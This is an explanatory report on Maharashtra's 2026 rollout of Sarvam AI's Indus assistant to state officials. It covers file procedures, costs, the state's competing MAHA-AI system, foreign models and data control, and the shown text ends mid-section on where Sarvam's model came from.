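# Maharashtra's deployment of Sarvam's Indus AI to 2,500 officials

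## Background: government files in Maharashtra, and what Sarvam and Indus are

Maharashtra, the western Indian state whose capital is Mumbai, has begun giving some of its civil servants an AI assistant for office paperwork. In August 2026 the state approved Indus, a product of the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, for about 2,500 officials. On 28 October the chief minister launched the state's version, MahaINDUS. Officials can use it to draft letters, translate or summarise documents, analyse figures, and turn scanned pages into searchable text. It works in 22 languages, including Marathi, the state's official language. Its usefulness and the harm a mistake could do both depend on the paperwork, which follows fairly strict rules.

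### How a file moves

The Government of Maharashtra's *Maharashtra Manual of Office Procedures, 2023* (2023) sets out the rules for handling files in the Mantralaya, the state secretariat in Mumbai. If a district hospital writes to ask for a new post for a second anaesthetist, the letter goes to the department's central registry. One clerk there scans and uploads it, and another records the sender, the subject and the desk that should deal with it. A desk is the basic working unit of a department and consists of a clerk-typist, one or more assistant section officers, and a desk officer or under secretary in charge. The electronic file system, eOffice, gives the letter a number that nobody can edit. The desk officer reads the letter, decides how urgent it is and passes it to the assistant who handles that subject.

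The assistant places the letter in a file, opening a new one if the subject needs it. One half of the file holds correspondence, and the other holds the file notings, which are the written comments and recommendations that officials add before anyone makes a decision. The first noting takes the most work because the assistant has to check the letter's statements, obtain any missing information, find the relevant law and precedents, propose a course of action with alternatives, and say which authority can decide.

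A desk officer who agrees with the note signs below it, and one who disagrees writes another. The file moves up from officer to officer this way, through no more than three levels if the department follows the manual. A new post costs money, so this file also goes to the Finance Department. Officers sign electronically at each step. Nobody may remove a note or paste over it, so corrections are added as new notes, and the file keeps a record of who recommended what, including any mistakes.

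Once an officer or minister with the necessary authority decides, the desk drafts the document that conveys the decision. This is often a letter. For a new scheme or another important decision, it is a Government Resolution (GR), the formal written order recording a department's decision. The manual's specimen GR sanctions a new post and has lines for the budget head and the Finance Department's agreement. An authorised officer signs the GR on behalf of the state's Governor. The desk then sends out the clean copy and marks the file as finished or awaiting a reply.

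Many cases need much less writing than this. For repetitive business such as leave, pensions and car advances, the Government of Maharashtra manual replaces the note with a checklist, which the official fills in and submits with a standard reply. A passing matter needs no note, and a request for more information needs a few sentences. Long notes are for problems and policy. If offices follow the manual, they already have templates for routine work, so a machine that writes free text is most useful in the harder cases, where an official who relies on a wrong rule or an invented precedent can also do the most damage.

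eOffice itself came out of a disaster. On 21 June 2012 a fire in the Mantralaya destroyed the files of many departments; Minhas (2013), in *Maharashtra Mantralaya starts going paperless with e-office*, put the loss at over 63,000 files, with no backup. The state compared two electronic systems. One came from the Indian company TCS and the other, eOffice, from the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the Indian government's own information technology body. It chose eOffice, as Aggarwal, Singh and Bohra (2023), in *Case Study on implementation of eOffice in Mantralaya, Mumbai*, explain, partly because they thought a central government product more reliable. The authors, two state IT officials and a consultant, describe the position in about 2013, when the system had more than 6,000 users.

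The software carries a file from one officer's screen to the next, logs every movement, and shows managers whose desk a file is stuck on. Aggarwal and colleagues complained that staff often used it only to track physical files, which they still processed by hand. A later government, under Eknath Shinde, decided that every state office should go paperless from 1 April, according to The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra govt forms committee for effective implementation of e-office system*. But the 2023 manual still has a "transition mode" in which the paper moves and the computer only tracks it.

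### Marathi, English and the old scans

By law, nearly all of this work should be in Marathi. *The Maharashtra Official Languages Act, 1964* (Government of Maharashtra, 1965) makes Marathi the language of official business, except for purposes the state exempts by rule. A 2021 amendment specifies that official business includes internal affairs, letters to the public, "all noting, drafting", decisions, resolutions and manuals. Officials who ignore the Act can face disciplinary action.

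The state does not appear to publish any count of how much government work is done in Marathi and how much in English, but it has repeatedly reprimanded officials for not using Marathi. In a 2014 resolution, the Government of Maharashtra acknowledged that citizens and their elected representatives kept pointing out that offices were failing to use the language. The following year, the state admonished Environment Department staff who had done their paperwork in English for over two years and threatened to withhold increments and promotions, according to The Hindu's *Ignoring Marathi may prove costly for officials* (2015). In 2020 the government was still receiving repeated complaints, and the cabinet ordered disciplinary action (Government of Maharashtra, 2020). Another order in February 2025 also covered speech, according to The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt Mandates Marathi In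 All Official Communications, Non-Compliance To Face Action*.

The repeated reprimands suggest that not everyone follows the rule, but they don't show what share of the files is in English. The 2023 manual is available in English. Its one paragraph on official language refers staff to the Official Languages Act of 1963, the central government's law on Hindi and English, and doesn't mention the state's own Act. An assistant for these officials has to read and write both Marathi and English.

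It would also have to handle old records, many of which can be displayed on a computer but not searched. A scanned page is an image, so a search for a word on it finds nothing until optical character recognition (OCR) software converts it into text. Under the Government of Maharashtra manual, scanned files are retrieved using details that someone types in during scanning: file number, subject, language and a few keywords. An official looking for every file that mentions a certain village will find only those for which someone entered the village's name.

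The scans may be poor material for OCR. The manual prescribes black and white at 100 dots per inch for ordinary text. At that setting, a line of 12-point type is about 17 pixels high, compared with about 50 at the 300 dots per inch that OCR guides commonly recommend. Marathi uses the Devanagari script, which places small vowel signs and dots above and below the main letters, and at 100 dots per inch some of those marks shrink to a pixel or two. The manual reserves higher settings for damaged pages and pages with images. It also advises departments to scan selectively, so some old papers have no scan.

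Aggarwal and colleagues report that searching for a paper document took 18 to 20 minutes on average and that 3 to 5 percent of files were lost or misplaced at any time. They cite an unnamed "sample study" for the search time, and they were making the case for a system they had installed, so the figures are better evidence that officials found searching a nuisance than of how long it took.

### What a language model does

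The software behind Indus is a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, developers run the model over a large body of writing and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. They then train it further, on examples and ratings of good answers, to make it an assistant that follows instructions.

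The basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts. For things that people write about constantly, the likely continuation is usually also the true one, but errors are more likely with rare details. Maharashtra's circulars carry references such as "Misc. 2022/C.R.45/Desk-18 (O&M)", and a model that has been trained on many of them can learn the format without retaining which number belongs to which circular. Asked for the order on an obscure allowance, it may produce a correctly formatted reference, with a plausible date, to a document that does not exist. The surrounding prose will be as fluent as usual, so readers cannot detect the error from the style. Developers reduce such errors by training models to answer "I don't know" and by having them look up real documents before answering, but a model can still misread a document it finds or cite one that does not support the point.

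### Sarvam AI and the making of Indus

Sarvam AI started in Bengaluru in 2023, and *Sarvam AI launches Indus, India's sovereign AI app* names Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar as its founders. The company owes much of its standing to the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's programme for building a domestic AI industry. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists Sarvam among 12 organisations that the mission selected to develop Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build products on. Northeast Herald's *Battle of the bots* puts the mission's support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore (about ₹2.47 billion) in money and subsidised computing. That is roughly 22 times what Maharashtra later set aside for Sarvam's products over two years.

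In February 2026 Sarvam presented its new models at the India AI Impact Summit, a government-hosted conference in New Delhi, and released the Indus app so the public could try them. The app appeared on Google's Play Store on 19 February with a waiting list, and by the next day people could sign in and chat, according to Business Today's *Indus by Sarvam* (2026). It ran on Android phones, iPhones and the web. Users could type or speak in 22 Indian languages and switch between them mid-conversation, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models*.

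Sarvam AI called the Indus release a limited beta, a test release to a restricted number of users, and was fairly frank about its limits. It described the model, which had 105 billion parameters, as "significantly smaller" than those behind the global chat apps. Computing capacity was short, so new users might have to wait. The app also lacked some ordinary features, such as a way to delete chats, which is a more serious problem when the chats contain government papers than in ordinary consumer use.

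Sarvam was already seeking government customers. In March it announced Chanakya, a business line for governments, large companies and other customers with strict security needs (Business Today, *Sarvam AI unveils ‘Chanakya’ vertical for critical, high-security AI needs*, 2026). In late July it reintroduced Indus as a workspace for organisations. IBM (2026) announced on 31 July that it would work with Sarvam on pilot projects for central and state governments, public bodies and regulated firms. Maharashtra's approval became public within a week.

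Sarvam AI's account of "sovereign AI" shifted a little between February and August. The phrase means AI under a country's own control, and people disagree about whether that has to cover the data, the computers, the model or all three. In its February post, Sarvam AI said sovereignty meant building every layer of the technology from the ground up. Its August announcement, *Sarvam partners with the Government of Maharashtra to deploy Indus*, instead emphasized keeping government data in India and letting the state inspect the systems, which a buyer could have even if some layers were not built from the ground up.

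The same announcement lists uses for Indus that closely match the steps in a file's journey. An assistant section officer who needs precedents can use it to research past policies. It can also draft notes and replies, and its OCR is meant for the unsearchable scanned Marathi records. According to the summary in Rediff's *Maharashtra Government Embraces Indigenous AI For Digital Transformation* (2026), the GR adds answering RTI requests, which citizens make under the Right to Information Act of 2005 to obtain official information.

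It also provides for a connection to eOffice, but only "wherever API access is available". An API lets one program exchange data with another. Without one, an official has to copy text by hand from the file to Indus and back. eOffice belongs to NIC, which also built MAHA-AI, the state's other assistant, so how easily officials can use Indus in their daily work depends partly on the maker of a competing tool.

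## What Maharashtra approved, what it costs and what has been launched

Maharashtra approved the purchase of Indus in August 2026 but did not launch anything until nearly three months later. The approval itself provides no evidence of how Indus performs in the state's offices.

### From a letter of intent to a launch

The first known step was a letter of intent, a statement that two parties plan to work together, which usually doesn't commit either to a sale. Maharashtra signed one with Sarvam and another with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Chief minister Devendra Fadnavis confirmed both alongside the state's 2026–27 budget, according to *Maharashtra partners OpenAI, Sarvam AI to boost state’s tech ecosystem*, on the trade news site Indiantelevision.com. The state probably signed the letters in February. The same announcement mentioned agreements with the engineering university IIT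 Bombay and with BharatGen, a consortium the university leads to build Indian language models. Lobo (2026), in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay, BharatGen Technology Foundation Ink Pact To Boost AI*, reports that those agreements were signed at the India AI Impact Summit that month.

With the budget, the government also announced a separate department for electronics, information technology and AI, with its own commissionerate. That department now pays for Indus, and the commissionerate runs the project. On 24 June the state launched MAHA-AI, the assistant that NIC built for it, according to ThePrint's *Fadnavis launches indigenous ‘Maha AI’ model, rolls out digital governance reforms* (2026). The state therefore already had one general-purpose assistant when it approved Indus as a second.

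On 6 August, Rediff reported the government resolution (GR) approving Sarvam's products. Sarvam's own announcement followed about a week later, and Asianet Newsable's *Maharashtra govt to deploy Sarvam AI's Indus for 2,500 officials* carried news agency ANI's version on 13 August. Both say that the state had approved the deployment and that officials would use Indus in future. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* also puts the officials' use of Indus in the future, though its headline suggests the deployment was further along.

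Fadnavis launched MahaINDUS at the Sahyadri state guest house in Mumbai on 28 October, 83 days after Rediff's report. That is close to the three months of set-up work described in the GR. There is no published evidence that officials used Indus for state business before the launch, although the engineers setting it up presumably tested it with some of them.

### Who approved it, and for whom

The High-Power Committee, chaired by the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, approved the Sarvam package. The Government of Maharashtra's *माहिती तंत्रज्ञानविषयक धोरण व प्रकल्प राबविण्यासाठी उच्चाधिकार समितीचे पुनर्गठन करणे* (2026) sets out the committee's powers, which the cabinet revised in February. A department's own committee can approve IT spending of between ₹10 lakh and ₹5 crore. The High-Power Committee approves anything above that, up to ₹100 crore, and larger projects also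 need cabinet approval. The Sarvam package costs ₹11.26 crore (₹112.6 million) over two years, so it needed no cabinet vote.

This committee, which approved Indus, includes the secretaries for finance, planning, revenue and several other departments. NIC built MAHA-AI, and its senior officer in the state also sits on the committee. It is not public what that officer argued or whether the committee discussed the overlap between the two assistants.

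It is also unclear whether other companies could bid. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments* gives the fullest account of the GR and reports that Sarvam proposed a set of products and offered the state a special "Foundation Partner" price, which looks like a negotiated deal. The article doesn't mention a tender, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one because a short news story could easily leave it out.

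The state was more cautious with an AI platform for police investigations. A committee decision published by the Maharashtra Police called for a tender to get competitive prices for hosting and deploying that platform. The state was to receive the intellectual property rights, and the committee wanted to see the results of a pilot in rural Nagpur before expanding the system. The comparison with the Indus deal is a little unfair on ownership, since customers who subscribe to an existing product do not normally expect to own it, but a tender and a pilot are as feasible for a subscription as for custom software.

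Press accounts of the GR don't explain how the state will choose the 2,500 users, who will be well under 1 percent of the several hundred thousand people it employs. eOffice had more than twice as many users in the Mantralaya alone in about 2013. Most officials in each department will not have an account, so Sarvam AI's description of the deployment as "at the level of the whole administration" can be true only of its spread across departments.

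Who gets the accounts will affect what the tool is used for. If they go to the assistant section officers who write the first notings, drafting and searching for precedents will matter most. Senior officers would have more use for summaries. If the state wanted to learn from the first year, it would probably give some accounts to both groups and ideally leave some comparable desks without Indus.

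### What is in the package

Indus accounts for nearly all of the published cost. Besides the drafting, RTI and OCR functions, Outlook Business lists project workspaces, data analysis and a connection to NIC's e-mail service. The e-mail connection, like the one to eOffice, depends on whether an API is available.

The state is also paying for forward-deployed engineers, vendor staff who work in the customer's offices to set up the product, connect it to existing systems and adapt it to the work. Sarvam charges ₹7 lakh per engineer per month. The GR allots ₹42 lakh for three months of set-up and adoption staff, which equals the price of two engineers. The committee agreed to keep two engineers on at the same rate from the end of those three months until December. Unless the state extends the arrangement again, they will leave within about two months of the launch, when many officials will have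 only just started using the system. The state can hire more engineers at the same monthly price.

Departments that want something more specialised can order a "Track Two" engagement, the GR's term for a project to rework one department's processes, starting at ₹50 lakh each. The published terms include no maximum price and no description of what a department gets for its money.

Two more items cover Sarvam models that are separate from Indus: Saaras, which turns speech into text, and Bulbul, which turns text into speech. The state will connect both to MAHA-AI for four months, after which it can stop if they don't work well enough. It will pay for what it uses, with no minimum. Saaras costs ₹0.50 a minute, so transcribing an hour-long meeting would cost ₹30 before tax. Bulbul costs ₹30 per 10,000 characters, or about ₹6 to read out a page of 2,000 characters. Sarvam will therefore be a supplier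 to MAHA-AI, which competes with Indus.

#### The tuberculosis calls

The package also includes a one-month trial of Samvaad, Sarvam's software for contacting citizens by telephone or WhatsApp. In the trial, Samvaad will call tuberculosis patients, speak to them in local languages to raise awareness of the disease, and analyse the quality of the calls. Each time a patient speaks, a voice agent typically uses speech recognition to turn the words into text, a language model to write a reply, and a text-to-speech model to read it aloud. If the speech recognition gets the words wrong, the agent can give a fluent reply to something the patient never said.

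Sarvam charges ₹6 lakh to develop the agent and ₹3 for each minute of use. The development fee equals the charge for 200,000 minutes of calls, so it will probably make up most of the bill for a one-month trial. If each call lasts three minutes, 10,000 calls would cost ₹6.9 lakh including the development fee, or ₹69 a call, while 100,000 calls would cost ₹15 lakh, or ₹15 a call. The trial could therefore cost much more per call than a permanent service.

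The trial's design also limits what the state can learn. Call quality matters because patients who can't understand the agent will hang up. But a month of calls cannot show whether more patients finish their treatment. Standard treatment for tuberculosis takes about six months, and one of the main problems is that patients stop early. To find out whether the calls help, the health authorities would have to follow the patients for the rest of their treatment and compare them with similar patients who got no calls, or calls from a health worker. No results appear to be public yet.

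### How the price adds up

The GR puts the "indicative" cost of Indus at ₹5.63 crore for the first year. The published prices make it possible to reconstruct this figure. A licence costs ₹1,200 per user per month for the first 12 months, against Sarvam's standard price of ₹2,500. For 2,500 users, that comes to

2,500 × ₹1,200 × 12 = ₹3.6 crore.

There is also a one-time fee of ₹50 lakh for professional services, the ₹42 lakh for set-up staff, and ₹25 lakh a year for platform maintenance. With the licences, these come to ₹4.77 crore. Adding 18 percent, India's usual rate of goods and services tax on software and IT services, gives ₹5.629 crore, which rounds to the published figure. The press accounts don't name the tax rate, but the close match suggests it was probably 18 percent.

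The two-year outlay of ₹11.26 crore is harder to explain, because it is exactly twice the first-year cost. The second year ought to be cheaper, since the state pays the services fee only once and the set-up charge covers three months. But Sarvam has promised the low licence price for only 12 months, so licences could cost more after that. The table gives both possibilities, in crores of rupees.

| Item | Year 1 | Year 2 if the discount continues | Year 2 at the standard price |
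|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for 2,500 users | 3.60 | 3.60 | 7.50 |
| Professional services | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Set-up staff | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total before tax | 4.77 | 3.85 | 7.75 |
| Total with 18% tax | 5.63 | 4.54 | 9.15 |
| Both years together | | 10.17 | 14.77 |

If the discount continues, the state has set aside about ₹1.1 crore more than it needs for the second year. At the standard rate, it would be about ₹3.5 crore short and could pay for only roughly 1,500 of the 2,500 users. The budget would cover all 2,500 at a price of up to about ₹1,507 per user per month.

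The simplest explanation is that someone doubled the first-year figure to get a round budget and left the second-year price for later. That would be normal for an "indicative" cost, but it leaves the state in a weak bargaining position when the discount ends, because officials will by then have a year of notes and workspaces in Indus, and Sarvam will know that switching is inconvenient. A written second-year price would have prevented this, and the GR may contain one that the newspapers didn't report.

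If the 12 months run from the approval in August, nearly a quarter of the discounted year had passed before the launch, but the state loses none of it if they run from the launch.

The first-year cost is about ₹22,500 per official, or nearly ₹1,900 a month, which is well above the advertised ₹1,200 because of tax and fixed charges. The cost per official rises if fewer people use the system, because the fixed charges stay the same. With 1,000 users, the first-year bill would be about ₹3.1 crore, or ₹30,800 each, assuming the state pays only for the accounts it opens. It is unclear from press accounts whether the state must pay for all 2,500 licences regardless, which would make the cost per user higher still.

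The ₹5.63 crore also covers only part of what the committee approved. It is the total of the four items in the table and excludes the tuberculosis calls, the speech models, any Track Two projects, and the two engineers who stay until December, who together cost ₹14 lakh a month before tax. Most of these costs are small, but ten Track Two projects at the minimum price would cost ₹5 crore before tax, more than the first year of Indus.

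### What went live in October

The version Fadnavis launched does the general work promised in August. It also has three named tools for specific jobs, which Swarnim Pradesh (2026) described in a Hindi report on launch day.

GR Expert is for finding old Government Resolutions and checking how later ones changed them. The checking is harder. The February resolution on the High-Power Committee, for example, refers to five earlier ones, issued between 2001 and 2011. Suppose an official wants to know who can approve a ₹150 crore computer system. Under the 2011 policy, as the Government of Maharashtra summarises it, every IT proposal above ₹5 crore went to the High-Power Committee. Since February, proposals above ₹100 crore have also needed the cabinet's approval. The old and new resolutions use much the same words, so a search by similarity of wording could easily return the 2011 version. An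 official who relied on it would write a noting that correctly sends the file to the committee but omits the cabinet.

A tool that links each resolution to those it replaces would prevent this, and would be useful even if it drafted nothing. The collection also keeps growing, and by late November the state had issued 729 resolutions in a single campaign to simplify its procedures, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra eyes zero bureaucracy, digital governance to cut human intervention* (2026). Neither the state nor Sarvam appears to have published how GR Expert tracks amendments or how often it gets them right.

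The second tool summarises e-mails. It isn't clear whether MahaINDUS can read an official's NIC mailbox directly, which would save more effort, or whether the official has to paste in each message.

The third tool, a bid evaluator, is meant to help officials compare the long documents companies submit in response to a government request for proposals, which officials score against stated criteria. The August accounts of the GR contain nothing like it beyond general references to analysing documents and data. It is also the tool closest to an actual decision, one that involves money and possible lawsuits, so who is responsible for its output matters more than it does for a summarised e-mail.

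#### MahaSarathi is a different system

MahaINDUS helps officials with documents. It is separate from the similarly named MahaSarathi, although Fadnavis launched it at a meeting called to review MahaSarathi. MahaSarathi combines data that different departments hold about citizens and welfare schemes, so that the state can check who is receiving a benefit, find people who don't qualify, and see whether a scheme helped those it paid. Swarnim Pradesh links Sarvam only to MahaINDUS.

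The two were also at different stages. In October Fadnavis described MahaSarathi as nearing its final phase, with departments still connecting their databases to it. He unveiled it on 26 November, Prokerala reported, four weeks after MahaINDUS. A mistake in MahaSarathi's data could cause a poor family to lose its payments even if no one had drafted anything, whereas a mistake in MahaINDUS affects citizens only if an official accepts it and acts on it.

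#### Claims to be first, and signs of use

At the launch, Fadnavis said that Maharashtra was the first state in India to use sovereign AI in this way. In June he had called MAHA-AI the first initiative of its kind in the country, according to Dainik Hawk's *महाराष्ट्र की 'महा एआई' देश में एक नई और अनोखी पहल*. Sarvam was more careful in August, calling Maharashtra "one of the first" to commit to sovereign AI on this scale. Phrases like "in this way" leave all these claims open to interpretation, and neither Fadnavis nor Sarvam supported them with a comparison of what other states were doing. Sarvam's claim is safer to repeat. The company hopes to sell to other states, so it has a reason not to call one customer the first, but it is also better placed than the chief minister to know what other states have bought.

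Fadnavis was more cautious about the state's digital systems in general. He said at the same meeting that building them was not enough. Departments had to actually use them and bring in as many users as possible, which he said would reveal faults that could then be fixed. This suggests that regular use had mostly not begun by 28 October.

Little information has come out since then. As of early December, neither the state nor Sarvam appears to have published how many of the 2,500 officials have logged in to MahaINDUS. The state does publish figures for some of its other digital projects. At the October meeting, Fadnavis reported more than one crore (10 million) registrations for MahaID, a new identity number for citizens, and in November the government announced it had finished 397 of 1,129 planned changes to its procedures.

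## Indus, the state's own MAHA-AI or foreign models

Maharashtra now uses three kinds of AI in its offices. It rents Indus from an Indian company, it runs MAHA-AI in its own data centre, and some of its police use software built on American models. Each option has a reasonable case for it, and much of the disagreement is about which kinds of control a government needs.

### Buying from an Indian company

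Sarvam AI's argument for Indus is that government data stays in India, on systems the state can inspect. According to Swarnim Pradesh, officials also received an assurance at the October launch that nobody would use government data to train AI models. Both assurances would apply to a confidential noting that an official pastes into MahaINDUS.

Sarvam's founders also object to foreign models on grounds of cost and dependence. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) takes its headline from a warning Vivek Raghavan gave at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. Rai, in *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform*, quotes him as saying that Indians who rely on foreign services pay twice, first for the text the models produce and then with their own data. Fees paid to Sarvam, by contrast, help fund the next Indian model.

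Readiness also favoured Sarvam, which had a working product, speech and OCR models to go with it, and engineers it could send to the Mantralaya. A state that builds its own system has to find those engineers itself.

The argument about paying twice applies more to consumers than to governments. The promise not to train models on customer data is fairly standard, and Microsoft and OpenAI also make it to business customers by default. The state can probably enforce it more easily against Sarvam, though, because Sarvam's staff and offices are within reach of Indian courts.

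### Running a public system

MAHA-AI is short for Maharashtra Hub for Advanced Artificial Intelligence. NIC Maharashtra's *Hon’ble Chief Minister of Maharashtra, launches MAHA-AI* (2026) describes it as a "sovereign, on-premises AI platform", meaning that it runs on site at the Maharashtra State Data Centre. Officials can use it to draft letters and notes, translate and summarise documents, write reports, and search the government's laws, resolutions and circulars. These uses cover most of what MahaINDUS does, including some of GR Expert's functions. According to Dainik Hawk, officials log in individually, can open only what their rank allows, and can choose between several AI models.

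Chief minister Devendra Fadnavis defended the system in June by telling officials that all sensitive information would stay under the government's direct control, stored and processed entirely on the state's own infrastructure, Hindustan Times reported. This is a stronger promise than Sarvam's, because a file can stay in India and still sit on a private company's computers. ThePrint reported that Fadnavis also called data the "new gold and new oil" and said the government had to use its own data through an indigenous model.

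One of MAHA-AI's jobs is to find people who have registered twice for a welfare scheme, which Indus does not appear to do. Hindustan Times links this to Ladki Bahin, which pays ₹1,500 a month to women from low-income households. The state has removed about 8 million ineligible or unverified applicants from the list, leaving 16.6 million, and officials hope MAHA-AI will make such checks faster. Someone who accepts a company processing draft letters might still want the list of these women kept on government premises.

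A public system should also be easier to connect to other government systems. Fadnavis said that every department would eventually use MAHA-AI as a "uniform" platform and the state would link it to eOffice, RTI requests, staff records and Aaple Sarkar, the portal where citizens apply for services. NIC makes eOffice, so it doesn't need another organisation's permission to build that link. If NIC charges no licence fee, an extra user costs the state little as long as the computers have spare capacity.

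The drawback of MAHA-AI is that NIC has to maintain and support it. Models go out of date within months, so NIC has to test and install new ones, find the chips to run them, and help officials who can't log in. Neither NIC nor the state appears to have published what MAHA-AI costs or how many people use it, so its cost can't be compared with that of Indus.

The state is not about to build a large model of its own either. It has agreed to share the cost of a centre in Pune that will develop Marathi language models, translation and speech technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Maharashtra to set up three AI centres*. The centre's budget is ₹20 crore over four years, about a twelfth of the central government's support for Sarvam. That could pay for useful Marathi components and test sets, some of which might end up in MAHA-AI.

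### Using the strongest foreign models

The most capable models come from American companies, and Sarvam conceded in February that its own was much smaller. If a better model makes fewer mistakes in a pension case, the pensioner benefits more from that than from the model being Indian. People who favour foreign models can also point to a system that Maharashtra's police already use.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented MahaCrimeOS AI in Mumbai on 12 December 2025, according to IANS's *Microsoft unveils next-gen AI platform to boost cybercrime investigations in Maharashtra*. The software helps officers investigate online crime by setting up cases, extracting information from evidence in several languages, looking up the relevant law, and helping draft notices to banks and telephone companies. MARVEL, a state-owned company that develops AI for the police, built it with Microsoft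 and CyberEye, a Hyderabad startup. It runs on Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI to All 1,100 Police Stations* reports early results from Nagpur, where the system was live in 23 stations. Fadnavis said that all 1,100 stations would get it. Investigators reported shorter delays in obtaining financial records and preparing case files, and officers who had avoided technical cases grew more confident. The article doesn't give figures for the time saved or compare these stations with ones that lacked the software, so it is modest evidence that the system helps and no evidence that an Indian model would have done worse.

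Microsoft supplies the cloud computing, the models and some engineering, while MARVEL and CyberEye adapt the system to police work. This arrangement is a fair answer to the charge of dependence because, if the state keeps the workflows and legal material, it can in principle connect them to a different model later. Someone would have to rewrite the instructions and repeat the testing, but that is much less work than starting again.

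Fadnavis said on 21 November that the state was developing two pilots of Tapas Sarathi, a system meant to support police investigations from the first complaint to the chargesheet, and would adopt the more effective one, according to Rediff's *How Technology Is Transforming Maharashtra Policing* (2026). The article does not name a supplier for either pilot, and it is unclear how Tapas Sarathi relates to MahaCrimeOS.

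OpenAI's direct role is smaller. It has the letter of intent from early 2026, but the state does not appear to have announced that it is buying ChatGPT for its officials.

### Why the state has two similar assistants

Neither the state nor Sarvam appears to have explained this publicly. In June, Fadnavis presented MAHA-AI as the future platform for all departments, and the approval of Indus became public about six weeks later.

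Rivalry between departments is a weak explanation. The electronics, IT and AI department pays for Indus and also provides the data centre infrastructure for MAHA-AI. Its secretary, Virendra Singh, presented MAHA-AI to ministers in June alongside NIC's senior officer in the state, and he attended the launch of MahaINDUS in October.

Five days before the MahaINDUS launch, NIC was still promoting its own system, MAHA-AI. NIC scientist Amod Suryavanshi told a conference in the Mantralaya that officials would be able to use it for letters, summaries, analysis and translation. Bhuvaneshwari S., who heads the commissionerate in charge of the Indus project, spoke at the same event. Swarnim Pradesh's *सरकारी सेवाओं में AI का बढ़ेगा इस्तेमाल* (2026) reports both speeches and mentions no plan to merge the assistants or divide the work between them.

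The only reported connection between Indus and MAHA-AI is the four-month trial of Sarvam's speech models inside MAHA-AI. The trial suggests that the department sees Sarvam partly as a supplier of components. Nobody has reported a shared login, a shared search index for resolutions, or a way to move a draft from one assistant to the other.

There are several sensible reasons to use both Indus and MAHA-AI. The state data centre may not have enough chips to serve every department, and Indus may read scans better. The department may also want a fallback, or want to compare the two before committing to one. A comparison would be the most useful of these, and the Tapas Sarathi pilots show that the state is willing to run one. The state would have to give similar officials the same tasks on both systems and publish the results. Otherwise, having two assistants mostly means that officials have to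 search both for earlier drafts and may get different answers about which resolution is in force.

### Central limits on foreign AI tools

In January 2025 the central government's finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on office computers and devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. That March, in Lok Sabha question 3031, the MP Murari Lal Meena asked the central IT ministry whether the government knew that such tools could send sensitive data to foreign servers, and what it had done about it. He also asked about Google and Gmail, which had been sending sensitive Indian data abroad for much longer.

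The finance ministry's instruction covered its own staff. It is unclear whether the instruction is still in force or how many other ministries have similar rules, and no order banning foreign AI from all government offices appears to be public. Maharashtra sets the rules for its own civil servants, so an instruction to central staff does not automatically bind them. The state unveiled MahaCrimeOS with Microsoft less than a year after the finance ministry's warning.

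The central government probably objected more to where the data went than to who had trained the model. In the same week as the finance ministry's instruction, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. An official who types a noting into a public chatbot sends it to the owner's servers, wherever they are. Running the same model on an Indian server avoids that problem, although there may be others.

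### Four questions about control

Control depends on the data, the computers, the origin of the technology, and who can inspect or stop the system. The three options differ on each of these. The table uses MahaCrimeOS to represent foreign models because it is the clearest example in the state.

| Question | MahaINDUS | MAHA-AI | MahaCrimeOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data? | In India, at an unnamed site | Maharashtra State Data Centre | Microsoft's cloud, location unpublished |
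| Who runs the computers? | Sarvam or an unnamed host | The state and NIC | Microsoft |
| Who made the model? | Unpublished | Unpublished; users have a choice | OpenAI, possibly others |
| Who made the chips? | Unpublished, probably Nvidia | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Who can inspect it? | The state, if the contract matches Sarvam's promise | The state and NIC | The state for its own part, Microsoft for the rest |
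| Who can stop it? | The state, Sarvam or the host | The state or NIC | The state or Microsoft |

#### The data and the computers

A foreign company can match Sarvam in keeping data in India. Microsoft has data centres in the country, including in Pune, and could store a customer's files there. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that a company under their jurisdiction controls, even when it is stored abroad. Keeping files in Pune would therefore not by itself protect them from such a demand if Microsoft ran the servers.

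Sarvam AI describes the computers behind Indus as "secure, audited infrastructure located entirely within India" but does not name the operator or the auditor. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* names the Indian cloud company Yotta as Sarvam's partner. Yotta may also host MahaINDUS, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. The operator matters because its administrators can usually access the machines that process the text. Encryption protects a document in transit and on disk, but ordinarily the computer has to decrypt the text before the model can use it.

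Raghavan made much the same point while defending Sarvam in November. He told Rai that data can leak whenever someone uses a model on outside servers, whether the model is open or proprietary. He meant foreign servers, but for the state, Sarvam's servers are also outside. His argument therefore favours MAHA-AI over Indus for the most sensitive files.

The state has since strengthened its own infrastructure slightly. It opened a disaster recovery data centre in Nagpur at the end of November, Swarnim Pradesh reported. A second site can keep government systems running if the first fails, which matters to a secretariat that lost tens of thousands of files in a fire. It is not publicly known whether MAHA-AI has a backup there.

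#### The model and the chips

Sarvam has a good claim to have made its main model in India. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the company trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch rather than building on another company's model. This was a change from Sarvam's model of May 2025, which NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025) lists as a development of Mistral Small, made by the French company Mistral.

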